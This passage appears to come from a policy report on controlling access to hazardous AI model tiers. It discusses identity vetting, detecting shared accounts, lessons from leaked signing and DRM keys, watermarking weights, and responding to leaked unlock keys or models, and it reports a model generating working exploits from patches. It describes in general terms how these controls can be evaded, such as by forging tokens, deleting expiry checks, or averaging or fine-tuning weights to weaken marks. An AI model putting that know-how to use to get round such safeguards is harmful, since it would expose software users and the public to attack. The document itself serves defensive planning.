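A holder could also build the tier into a product, giving thousands of unvetted people access. OpenAI forbids holders to resell Daybreak or forward outsiders' requests to it. Anthropic lets security firms use their access for clients if they get separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff must review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

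### Keeping records

Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cybersecurity programme. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, which people can then review. The cloud service Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this human review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an existing exemption from retention.

Security firms have good reasons to object to these records, which may describe flaws their clients have not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI generally requires a separate safety process for GPT-6 Cyber projects that keep no data.

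Records are most useful when they identify a person. OpenAI can show usage for each API key, so a company that gives every project its own key can see which key has leaked. If 50 projects share a key, the company sees only that the key's total usage has gone up. Separate keys also make revocation less disruptive, because the other 49 projects can keep running.

### Looking for shared accounts

A provider can look for several signs that more people are using an account than it approved:

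- logins from two cities too far apart for one person to have travelled between them
- many new devices or simultaneous sessions
- activity at all hours of the day
- sudden changes in language, subject or writing style
- far more requests than one person could read the answers to
- connections through services that hide the user's location

All of these signs also have innocent explanations. A company network can make an employee in Madrid appear to be in Dublin, and a researcher may work in two languages. The volume of requests has become a particularly poor sign because one honest user can leave several AI agents running overnight.

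Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if sharing is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 holders share their accounts, and a detector flags 90% of those who share and 2% of those who don't. It flags

10 × 0.90 = 9 sharers

990 × 0.02 ≈ 20 honest holders

At these assumed rates, about two-thirds of the flagged holders would have done nothing wrong, which is why a provider should not automatically close every flagged account.

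A better first response is to end the session and ask for a new signature from the hardware key. This locks out a stranger with a copied session, while an honest user only has to touch the device to continue. It does not catch a key holder who touches the device for someone else, so the provider also has to examine the requests and, for a company account, ask the administrator to identify who made them.

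### The cost to privacy and to independent researchers

Applicants have to give up their anonymity. Anthropic may ask for a live selfie as well as a physical photo ID. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). Anthropic promises not to train models on this data or share it for marketing, but may have to disclose it in response to a legal demand. OpenAI has also used Persona to check new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*).

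This adds little to the checks a bank's security team already goes through, but it is a bigger sacrifice for someone who reports software flaws under a pseudonym, perhaps because a company has threatened to sue them or their government is hostile to such research. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, whatever documents the applicant has.

Independent researchers get less powerful access as well. OpenAI tested how often its models complete requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue and 1.5% with no special access. Blue helps with other defensive tasks, but the model will do hardly any of this advanced work for an individual who has it.

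Anthropic is more generous in letting individuals with Defense Access use Mythos. But to carry out authorised attacks, a freelance tester has to apply as a firm. A small firm with no recognised accreditation, membership or recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. These conditions exclude people who invent a company to get access, but they also exclude some skilled people who work alone.

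Mistakes are hard on individuals because they have no account manager to call. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April wrote that their work account could not use Advanced Account Security. OpenAI support suggested a personal account, which then failed verification. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user reported losing access a day after being approved.

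Two complaints do not show how common such problems are, but OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told the affected users to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. A security researcher who depends on the model could lose access during an investigation, so a provider should offer a quick appeal to a person with the authority to correct the decision.

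### Whether the measures reduce misuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published results showing whether these measures reduced misuse. OpenAI claims on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks meaningfully reduce the risk, but it gives no figures there and does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops and promotes passkeys, published an article arguing that OpenAI's hardware rule makes compromised accounts harder to create, test and resell. The claim is plausible given how the keys work, but it is not based on measurement. The rule should greatly reduce phishing and the use of copied passwords, but there is little reason to expect it to change how a disloyal key holder behaves.

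OpenAI probably already has the information to test whether the hardware rule reduced account takeovers. It could compare the rate of takeovers among individual members before and after the rule, using organisations, which the rule did not cover, as a comparison group. It would have to allow for the members who left because of the rule and for the other safeguards it introduced at about the same time. Credential sharing would be harder to count because OpenAI would see only the cases it detected.

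## What leaked signing keys and copy-protection keys teach about revocation

Hardware keys and short-lived tokens do not protect a hosted tier from somebody who can make valid tokens. Cloud companies sign tokens with their own keys, and thieves have stolen at least one such key. Other leaked keys controlled how computers start up or protected films from copying. How much damage the owners could undo depended mainly on whether they still ran the machines that checked the key.

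### One key that opens every account

A signing key is a private key that a company uses to vouch for data. It works like the private key behind a passkey, but a cloud company can use its signing key to vouch for all its users rather than just one.

When someone logs in, the company's identity system creates and signs a token that names the account. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox named in the token, without asking for the password again. A stranger who has the signing key can therefore create a token for any account without the owner's password or hardware key. Because the signature is genuine, checking it does not reveal that the identity system never issued the token. Making tokens expire after ten minutes does not help, because the stranger can sign another one.

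In 2023, a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These findings come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts.

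The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced keys for business accounts automatically but still replaced those for consumer accounts by hand. It stopped the manual replacements in 2021 after a major outage linked to them. It had no system to warn staff about old keys that were still active. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open government and business mailboxes too.

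State Department staff noticed the intrusion on 15 June using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed the group had stolen ordinary logins or infected users' devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. The Board dates this discovery to 26 June but also says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, so the order is unclear. By 27 June Microsoft had also cleared stored data from its systems so that tokens already signed with the key stopped working. Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests it had lost its access.

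Microsoft could end the attack without customers installing anything, because its own servers checked the tokens. But it could not get the stolen emails back, and the group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key without establishing how it happened, so it could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

A provider of a hosted hazardous tier could recover from a theft in the same way if it can replace its signing keys quickly without breaking the service. Replacing a key, known as key rotation, stops the old key from opening anything issued afterwards. A provider that rotates its keys automatically every few weeks will find an emergency replacement much easier than one that has not done it for years. The provider should also give each vetted organisation a log of its own use, because the organisation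 is best placed to spot a request that none of its staff made.

Customers whose programs use Anthropic's ten-minute tokens also have a signing key to protect. Anyone who stole a customer's key could pose as any of that customer's approved programs until someone noticed and Anthropic stopped accepting the key.

### Test keys in computers already sold

Secure Boot is a feature of modern computers that allows only approved software to run during startup. Its master key, called the Platform Key, controls which other keys and programs the computer accepts. Computer makers are supposed to create their own Platform Keys, but some sold devices with test keys that their firmware suppliers had included in sample code. (Firmware is the software built into a device that starts it up.)

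The security company Binarly found a Platform Key whose name contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". According to Binarly (2025), the private half of one such key leaked in 2023. Anyone who had it could bypass Secure Boot and run malicious software before the operating system started. SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay* describes a talk on the problem by Binarly's Alex Matrosov and Fabio Pagani, who call it PKfail. PKfail affected hundreds of device models, and the practice of shipping test keys had been known since 2016.

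Binarly told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, about the problem in April 2024 and disclosed it publicly in July. The talk's slides, *PKfail* (2024), report that users then uploaded 10,095 firmware files for checking, and 791 (about 8%) contained an untrusted key. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload a file, so the share among all computers may be different.

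Neither Binarly nor the companies that created the test keys could switch them off. CERT/CC advises owners to install new firmware from the manufacturer and points to a tool for replacing the key, but both require someone to change every affected computer. Secure Boot has a list of forbidden software, but this is little help when the leaked key ultimately controls its lists.

Some keys are even harder to replace. Boot Guard, a related protection that checks the firmware itself, relies on a fingerprint of key data that the manufacturer burns permanently into the hardware. If the matching private key leaks, the device may remain vulnerable for as long as anyone uses it.

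An open-weight model with a leaked unlock key would be harder to repair than these computers. Owners of vulnerable computers have good reason to install a new key, because the old one puts their own data at risk. But someone who wants to misuse a model would want to keep the old file, and the developer cannot make them update it.

### Revocation lists and expiry dates

A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate.

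The authority can put the certificate on a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that browsers can consult. But the list protects only users whose browsers receive it, and an attacker who controls someone's internet connection may be able to block the download. If browsers refused to open any page without an up-to-date list, a broken list server would make thousands of legitimate websites unreachable. Browsers have therefore often accepted certificates they could not check.

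Expiry avoids this problem because a browser needs only a clock to check whether a certificate has expired. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, decided to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. According to Hicks's *47 day certificates*, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. DigiCert reports that Apple proposed the change and that Google, which had previously promoted a 90-day limit, quickly voted for it.

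If a key is equally likely to leak at any point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, a thief can use the key for an average of 199 days (398 ÷ 2) under the old 398-day limit and 23.5 days (47 ÷ 2) under the new 47-day limit.

The drawback is more frequent renewal. A website with 47-day certificates needs about eight a year, which is impractical without automation. Microsoft's outage shows that staff may put off replacing keys by hand when doing so is risky.

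The Forum is also reducing, from 398 days to ten, how long an authority may rely on an old check that the applicant controls the web address. A provider of a hazardous tier could adopt a similar rule. An organisation would have to confirm every few weeks that its approved users still worked there, and the provider would cut off anyone the organisation did not confirm.

Expiry dates and revocation lists work only if a machine outside the attacker's control checks them. A developer could write an expiry date into the program that applies an unlock key to a downloaded model, but a user could delete the check or set back the computer's clock. Someone who knows which weights to swap does not need the program. An expiry date can restrict a model on a holder's premises only if the weights stay inside protected hardware that enforces the date.

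### Films on discs that everyone owns

Copy protection is the closest match to a locked open-weight model. A film studio sells an encrypted film to millions of strangers, along with players that contain the means to decrypt it, and usually has no connection to those players afterwards.

CSS, the copy protection on DVDs, relied on keys that many players shared. *Renewable Traitor Tracing* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007) explains that this made it impossible to revoke individual users. A new disc that blocked a leaked key would also have failed for honest customers whose players used that key. After attackers broke CSS in 1999, anyone could decrypt DVDs with freely available software. An unlock key shared by every laboratory has the same weakness.

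HDCP protects video on the cable between a player and a television. Every device has its own private key, but a central authority calculates all of them from one master key. Somebody published the master key in September 2010. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel, which developed HDCP, had confirmed the key was real.

*Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that anyone with the master key could calculate a working private key for a device the authority had never approved. Blacklisting that device would achieve little, because its maker could immediately calculate another key. An eavesdropper on the cable who had the master key could also work out the key that protected the video.

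Scott Crosby and colleagues had already warned in 2001 that anyone with a modest number of device keys could reconstruct the master key. Giving each holder a personal key is therefore not enough if several holders can combine their keys to work out everyone else's.

The HDCP leak made little practical difference to most people. Intel said that several hundred licensed companies would keep using the system and that it could take legal action against makers of devices that exploited the leak, according to TechSpot's *Intel*. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a report that attackers would need custom hardware, whereas software had been enough to defeat CSS. A developer should not expect a leaked unlock key to be so harmless, because it works on an ordinary computer and a criminal can misuse the model without a licence or a manufacturer that the developer could sue.

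### How a disc can exclude one player in a million

The designers of AACS, the copy protection used on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, wanted a way to exclude a compromised player without affecting the others. So they used broadcast encryption, which sends everyone the same encrypted message but lets only permitted receivers read it.

The film on each disc is encrypted with a disc key. The disc also carries headers, each containing the disc key encrypted for one group of players. A permitted player finds the header for its group, decrypts the disc key and plays the film. A revoked player belongs to none of the groups on the disc, so it cannot decrypt the disc key.

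It is hard to choose the groups so that the disc needs few headers and each player stores few secrets. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) solves this with the subset-difference method. A "stateless" player needs only the secrets installed at the factory and the current disc, so it never has to receive updates or remember earlier discs.

The method arranges the players in a tree. The top point splits into two branches, and each branch keeps splitting in two until every player has its own end point. Each possible group contains all the players below one point in the tree except those below another point further down.

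Take eight players, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right, and suppose that the authority wants to revoke players 1 and 3. It can cover the other six with three groups:

- all eight players except those in the left half, which leaves players 5 to 8
- players 1 and 2 except player 1, which leaves player 2
- players 3 and 4 except player 3, which leaves player 4

The authority encrypts the disc key once for each group. For example, player 6 can open the first header, while players 1 and 3 cannot open any header.

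For r revoked players, Naor and colleagues prove that the authority never needs more than

2r − 1 headers

With two revoked players this gives three headers, as in the example. With 100 revoked players it gives 2 × 100 − 1 = 199, whether there are a thousand players or a billion. In simulations with revoked players scattered at random through the tree, the average was lower, at about 1.25r, or 125 headers for 100 revoked players.

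#### What each player stores

A player belongs to far too many possible groups to store a separate key for each. Instead, it stores secret numbers called labels, from which it can calculate the group keys when it needs them. A one-way function takes the label of a point in the tree and produces a group key and labels for the two points below it. The player can therefore calculate labels further down the tree but not further up.

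Every player lies inside a series of nested branches. For each branch, the authority gives the player the labels of the points just beside the player's path down the tree. From these labels the player can calculate the key of any group that contains it, but not the key of a group that excludes it, because that would require the label of a point on its own path.

Twenty splits produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end points, enough for about a million players. The smallest branch that contains a given player requires one label, the next requires two, and so on up to 20 for the whole tree. One more secret covers discs that revoke nobody. The total is

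(1 + 2 + … + 20) + 1 = 210 + 1 = 211 labels

Naor and colleagues also describe a simpler method, called complete subtree, where each group is everyone below a single point. The table compares both methods with a system that encrypts the disc key separately for every player.

| Method, with 1,048,576 players and 100 revoked | Headers on each disc | Secrets in each player |
|---|---|---|
| A separate header for every player | 1,048,476 | 1 |
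| Complete subtree | Up to about 1,340 | 21 |
| Subset difference | Up to 199 | 211 |

At 16 bytes each, 199 headers take up about 3 kilobytes, compared with almost 17 megabytes for the separate headers. Naor and colleagues calculated that the 3 megabytes reserved for this purpose on a DVD Audio disc would be enough for about 250,000 revocations. The system then in use for those discs could handle about 10,000.

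The method also avoids HDCP's weakness, because the owners of revoked players cannot decrypt a new disc even if they all pool their labels. The authority still has to protect the secrets it uses to create the labels, because anyone who stole those secrets could calculate any player's keys.

### Why revocation protected only new discs

A disc's headers are permanent. If the authority revokes player 1 in May, discs made in June can exclude it, but a disc made in April still has a header that player 1 can open. Freedom to Tinker (2007), a blog by the Princeton researchers, notes that a blacklisted player can still play existing discs.

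Protecting the new discs was also slow. The first compromised player key appeared on the internet in February 2007. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that the first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months later. This was partly because contracts gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice to update customers' players before the old keys stopped working.

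On 17 May, five days before the new discs officially went on sale, a company called SlySoft updated its copying software to work with them. SlySoft apparently had a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the known ones. The authority could blacklist this key too, but that would take at least another 90 days, and attackers could keep more keys in reserve.

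Freedom to Tinker later reported that studios had released four generations of discs with different keys and that popular copying tools could decrypt them all. Each new generation protected films only until attackers caught up, which they often did quickly.

The authority also made the attackers' work easier. A February 2007 post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series found that all the discs released by then appeared to accept the same 512 decryption keys. Each player could calculate one of the 512, so a single published key opened every existing disc. The authority could have used different sets on different discs, which would have forced attackers to find and publish many more keys.

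#### When it is better not to revoke

Revocation can also provoke a worse leak. An earlier post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) series describes an attacker who has secretly extracted a player's keys. Each week the attacker publishes the keys to a few films but keeps the player's keys secret, because the authority would blacklist them if it could identify them.

Suppose the authority finds out anyway. If it blacklists the player, the attacker can no longer open new films and has no reason to keep the player's keys secret. Publishing them would let anyone open every disc made before the revocation. If the authority does nothing, the attacker continues to release a few films at a time, but most of the old ones stay protected. The authority may therefore prefer to wait, and an attacker who understands this can release films just slowly enough to avoid being blacklisted.

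The developer of a locked open-weight model could face a similar choice. Suppose a criminal group has the unlock key and secretly sells answers from the unlocked model. The key is worth money to the group only while few other people have it. If the developer excludes the group from its next release, the old key becomes less valuable and the group may publish it. The developer should still exclude a group it knows to be criminal, since a more capable model would probably let the group do more harm. But the developer should first warn the people whose systems would be at risk if the old key became public.

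A hosted provider does not have this problem, because a credential that it has disabled is harmless even if the thief publishes it.

### Tracing the source of a leak

An authority can revoke the right player only if it knows which player's key leaked. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed giving each holder a different set of keys so that a leaked set could be traced to its source. A pay-television company could then buy an illegal decoder, examine the keys inside it and find the subscriber who had supplied them.

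Tracing can still work when several subscribers mix their keys to hide the source. Suppose the company splits the key for a broadcast into 100 parts, and a decoder needs one key to open each part. Any of 20 different keys can open a given part, and each subscriber gets one of the 20 at random. If three subscribers build an illegal decoder together, at least one of them must have supplied 34 or more of its 100 keys. An innocent subscriber would share only about five keys with the decoder by chance, so the company can identify at least one of the three with confidence. It may not find the other two, because they could have contributed very few keys.

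The subset-difference method allows the authority to trace leaked keys even if nobody can open the decoder to look at them. The authority makes test discs that work on only some players and checks which discs the decoder can play. If the keys came from a single player, each test can rule out half of the remaining players, so about 20 tests would find the source among a million.

*Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* points out that a company can exclude an identified traitor from further broadcasts and that legal evidence of the traitor's identity may deter others. Neither measure stops the leaked keys from working on material the company has already sent out.

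#### The key that everyone shares

A holder can avoid being traced by leaking something other than their personal keys. Every player that opens a disc obtains the same disc key, whichever header it used. Jin and Lotspiech point out that someone who leaks this shared key, or the decrypted film, remains anonymous because any permitted player could have produced it.

The designers of AACS responded with sequence keys, which cause different players to show very slightly different versions of a film. In one of Jin and Lotspiech's examples, the disc contains 16 variants of each of 15 short clips. Each player can decrypt only one variant of each clip. The variants are combined into 256 versions of the film, any two of which differ in at least 14 of the 15 clips. If a clip lasts two seconds, the 15 additional variants of each one add

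15 clips × 15 variants × 2 seconds = 450 seconds

of video to the disc. The studios were willing to give up about 480 seconds on a disc with a two-hour film.

When an illegal copy appears, the authority can see which version of the film it came from. If a billion players are in use, about four million of them show that version. A player's version changes from film to film, so an illegal copy of a second film from the same player would reduce the suspects to about 15,000, and a third to about 60. A fourth would usually identify the player. Attackers who combine versions from several players make the search longer.

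The designers had required every manufacturer to build this system into its players, but in early 2007 the Princeton researchers had not seen or heard of any disc that used it. A developer could easily make the same mistake with a model. The developer has to mark the copies before handing them out, because it cannot mark a file that has already leaked.

### Personal delivery of an unlock key

A developer could use broadcast encryption to deliver the unlock keys for its open-weight models. It would give each vetted laboratory a hardware device containing its own set of labels. With each new model, it would publish the encrypted unlock key with headers that only the approved laboratories' devices could open. If a laboratory lost its approval, the developer could exclude it from the next release without contacting the others or replacing their devices.

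With 40 laboratories, the developer could encrypt the unlock key separately for each one and would not need the subset-difference method. The method is most useful with thousands or millions of receivers, and a group that large is usually too large to trust with an irrevocable key.

Personal delivery also protects the unlock key only until it arrives. Once a laboratory's device has decrypted it, an employee can post it anonymously, just as the owner of a player can pass on a disc key. All 40 laboratories have the same unlock key, so the developer could not tell which one had leaked it. The device could prevent leaks by keeping the decrypted key inside and running the model there, but then the security would come from the device rather than from the lock in the weights.

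#### Marking each laboratory's copy

The developer could try to give each laboratory a slightly different secret. This is hard with an unlock key for a single public file but easier with an add-on weight file, such as a removable virology module. The developer could change the numbers in each laboratory's copy by amounts too small to affect the answers, and record who received which version. If a copy appeared on the internet, the developer could compare it with those records, much as Mistral recognised the leaked Miqu model by its watermark.

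Marks in weights may be easier to remove than the ones in AACS. Jin and Lotspiech assume that an attacker with two variants of a film clip can use either one but cannot create a third valid variant. This is reasonable for separately encrypted clips, but weights are numbers that anyone with a copy can change. Two dishonest laboratories could average their copies, or one could train its copy a little further, and either step might weaken the mark without removing the dangerous ability. A developer would have to test its marks against both before relying on them.

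Even a perfect mark would only identify the source, and the leaked module would keep working.

#### A new key for the next model

Key rotation has the same limit. If a developer gives each model its own unlock key and one key leaks, the other models stay locked, but anyone with the leaked key and the matching model file can still unlock that model. Publishing the model again with a new lock wouldn't help, because people could still use the old file.

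Film studios can tolerate this better than AI developers can. A studio whose old discs can be copied loses only sales, and it can still earn money from new films. If an old model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, releasing a newer model with working protection does not reduce that danger. Rotation is more useful for a cybersecurity tier, because defenders can repair the flaws that the old model can find, and attackers usually want the newest model most.

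The developer should generate the key for each release independently, so that a leaked key unlocks only one model. Deriving all the keys from a single master secret would make them easier to back up, but a thief who took that secret could unlock every model already released, and every later one until the developer noticed the theft and changed the secret.

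## Responding when a key or a model leaks

Generating each key independently limits what one leaked key can open, but someone still has to respond when a key appears on a forum. The first report may come from a customer, a journalist or a company that searches public code. It has to reach someone who can act on it, which did not happen with the first warning about xAI's key. An issuer needs a public address for such reports and someone on duty at all hours who can cut off a key holder without asking permission.

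### The steps and their target times

| Step | Hosted access | Unlock key or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the leak | 1 hour: check that the credential is real and active | 4 hours: try the key, or compare the file with the original, on a computer with no internet connection |
| Decide what leaked | 1 hour: one credential, an administrator's account or the provider's own signing key | 4 hours: which releases the key or file opens |
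| Cut off access | 15 minutes after confirmation | 24 hours: stop downloads and stop sending out the key; existing copies keep working |
| Warn those at risk | The holder at once; makers of affected software within 3 days | 24 hours |
| Find the source | 7 days | 30 days, with a real chance of never finding it |
| Decide on further releases | Before restoring the holder's access | Before sending any holder another key |

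These are suggested targets, not legal deadlines. If the evidence about a hosted credential is unclear, the provider should cut off the credential before investigating, because a false alarm creates only a few hours of work for the holder. After an irrevocable leak, the team should warn people before looking for the source, because finding the source does not stop anyone from using the key. A team that cannot tell what leaked should follow both columns, since a thief with an employee's login may also have copied files.

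### Replacing a hosted key without locking out its holder

A company may have put one API key into dozens of programs. If the key leaks and the provider disables it, the thief loses access, but so does every program until someone installs a new key. In a routine replacement, the old and new keys both work for a few days so that the programs keep running. After a leak, this overlap would also let the thief keep using the old key.

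A stolen signing key causes more disruption. Once the provider stops accepting it, every token signed with it becomes invalid, so legitimate customers must log in again. Any server that has not yet received the new public key will also reject their new tokens.

If a leaked key gives access to a hazardous tier, the provider can often turn off only the dangerous abilities immediately and leave the ordinary model running for an hour or two while the holder installs a replacement key. A thief could still spend the holder's money during that time, but would get only what the public can buy. The provider also has to end open login sessions and look for keys or users the thief created, because an intruder with an administrator's account can set up another way in.

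Some holders will need their access to the tier restored quickly, for example because they are fighting off an attack that day. The provider should agree with holders in advance on how their administrators will prove who they are, such as with a signature from a registered hardware key.

### Working out what the thief took

The provider can reconstruct a theft only from records that it was already keeping:

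- the time of each request, the credential and session behind it, and the network address it came from
- the model version and which safeguards were off
- the text of the request and the answer
- every change to users, keys and permissions

The team asks the key holder which IP addresses, programs and working hours it uses, then separates out the requests that don't match. If the team cannot tell who made a request, it should assume that the thief has the answer. It then searches the model's answers to these requests for the names of software products and warns their makers about any exploit or unpatched flaw. A very large number of general questions suggests that the thief was distilling the model rather than looking for exploits.

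The provider can investigate a leak only as far back as its records go. If it deletes records after 30 days and notices the leak 45 days after it began, it has lost the first 15 days. The team should stop automatic deletion as soon as a report arrives. If the customer is exempt from record-keeping, the provider may know only how many requests the thief made, so it would have to warn the makers of any software the key's holder had been testing.

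Bills can reveal the theft of an API key earlier. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that eight Windows exploits cost Anthropic about $15,700 in model use, or roughly $2,000 each. A thief with a stolen API key would charge such work to the key's holder. An alert for unusual spending might therefore catch the thief within a day, but the issuer of an unlock key gets no such signal.

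If each project has its own key, the team can start looking for the leak in that project's computers and published code. The provider should restore access to the hazardous tier only after somebody has fixed the cause. If nobody can find the cause, the holder has to replace all its credentials, because the thief may have others.

### What is left when the grant is irrevocable

The developer can stop downloads and deliveries of the key and hold back any unreleased model that depends on the same secret. A shared key does not show who leaked it, so investigators have to rely on interviews, login records and whatever the leaker revealed when posting it.

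Finding the source of a leak matters mainly for the next release, because otherwise the same holder would receive the next key too. If the developer has not found the source after 30 days, it could offer the next hazardous tier only as a hosted service. For the model already leaked, the developer can try to get copies removed or help protect the people criminals might use it to attack.

#### The 2007 attempt to suppress an AACS key

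In early 2007 someone published a key on the forum Doom9 that could decrypt many HD DVD films. The group that ran AACS tried to remove it from the internet. By 17 April the group was sending legal notices to websites that showed or linked to the key, and most of the sites complied at first (Stanford, 2007).

On 1 May, after receiving a notice, the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts about the key and closing the accounts of people who had posted it, which led its users to rebel. Three days later Smalley (2007), in *AACS group will fight bloggers*, reported that thousands of websites had published the key. The digital rights group EFF put the number at hundreds of thousands and said the dispute had temporarily shut Digg down and inspired a song and T-shirts.

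The notices contained the key. A reader of Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) pointed out that somebody had published one, which spread the key further.

The AACS group relied on an American law against trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection. A developer could not be sure the law covers an unlock key, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

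The comparison with the AACS key has limits. Many people disliked copy protection and posted that key in protest, but fewer might want to spread a key that helps someone grow a virus. An unlock key for a tiered model is also too long to print on a shirt, unlike the AACS key. But a protester could still email it, and a criminal who already has a copy will not respond to a legal notice.

Takedown requests are worth sending privately to a few large file-sharing sites in the first hours, when removing the file may keep the key from casual users. The developer can identify the file by its hash, a fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. It should not threaten everyone who mentions the leak, and should start warning potential victims without waiting for the sites to reply.

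### Protecting software after a leak

If the leaked tier can write exploits, defenders have to patch their software before criminals use those exploits. Publishing a patch does not end the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits. It also gave the model 21 patches for the core of Windows, and the model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

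SecurityWeek reports that the model finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours. Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed computers, and the computers are typically not forced to restart until day 11. An attacker with the model could therefore have a week or more to use an exploit against an organisation that updates at a normal pace.

Many organisations are far slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the ratings company Moody's, which found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws. The data come from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so both figures may have changed.

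#### What Anthropic's ledger shows

A developer that leaks a hazardous tier may already know many of the flaws that criminals could find with it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In the update of 2 November 2026, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported.

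The true share is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) states on its dashboard that maintainers have released patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, though a patch protects only the people who install it. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include patches from maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, and that only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

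Some of the reports are also wrong or unimportant, so not all 4,866 open reports describe serious dangers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic, rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity notes that the number of flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger rose by only 15 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the figures are Anthropic's own. Garrity also takes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. The duplicates therefore suggest that Anthropic's models often find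 the same flaw more than once, so a thief with the same model could probably rediscover many flaws on the list.

After a leak, the developer has to decide whether to report possible software flaws to maintainers before people have checked them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. If the developer waits for human checks, criminals may find the serious flaws first, but if it sends everything at once, maintainers have to search thousands of weak reports for the few that matter. The developer should send unchecked reports only for flaws that look severe and affect widely used software, and say clearly that nobody has confirmed them.

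#### Why late repairs still help

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Garrity knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. After a leak, a defender can therefore start with systems that strangers can reach over the internet without logging in.

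Speed still matters for that small group. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. On average, the attacks began three days after the flaws were published (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

*The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer median of 242 days for 1,732 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The government may confirm an attack long after it began, which lengthens this figure. The catalogue also covers many older flaws, while Rapid7 looked only at those that attackers began to use in one quarter. Both results can be true, and a defender who missed the first week still has a good reason to install the patch.

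Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it followed. This is reassuring about attackers today, but it is little evidence of what they would do with a leaked model that was much better at writing exploits.

The developer can help by giving more defenders hosted access to the same tier, since criminals already have it. It also has to choose when to publish details of flaws. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high-severity and critical flaws from January 2027. A short deadline pushes maintainers to fix a flaw quickly, but if they miss it, attackers can read the details while the flaw is still unfixed.

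### Screening DNA orders after a biology leak

Software updates can't protect people from a new biological virus, but someone following a leaked model's instructions for making one may still have to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, which gives defenders a chance to stop a plan even after the leak.

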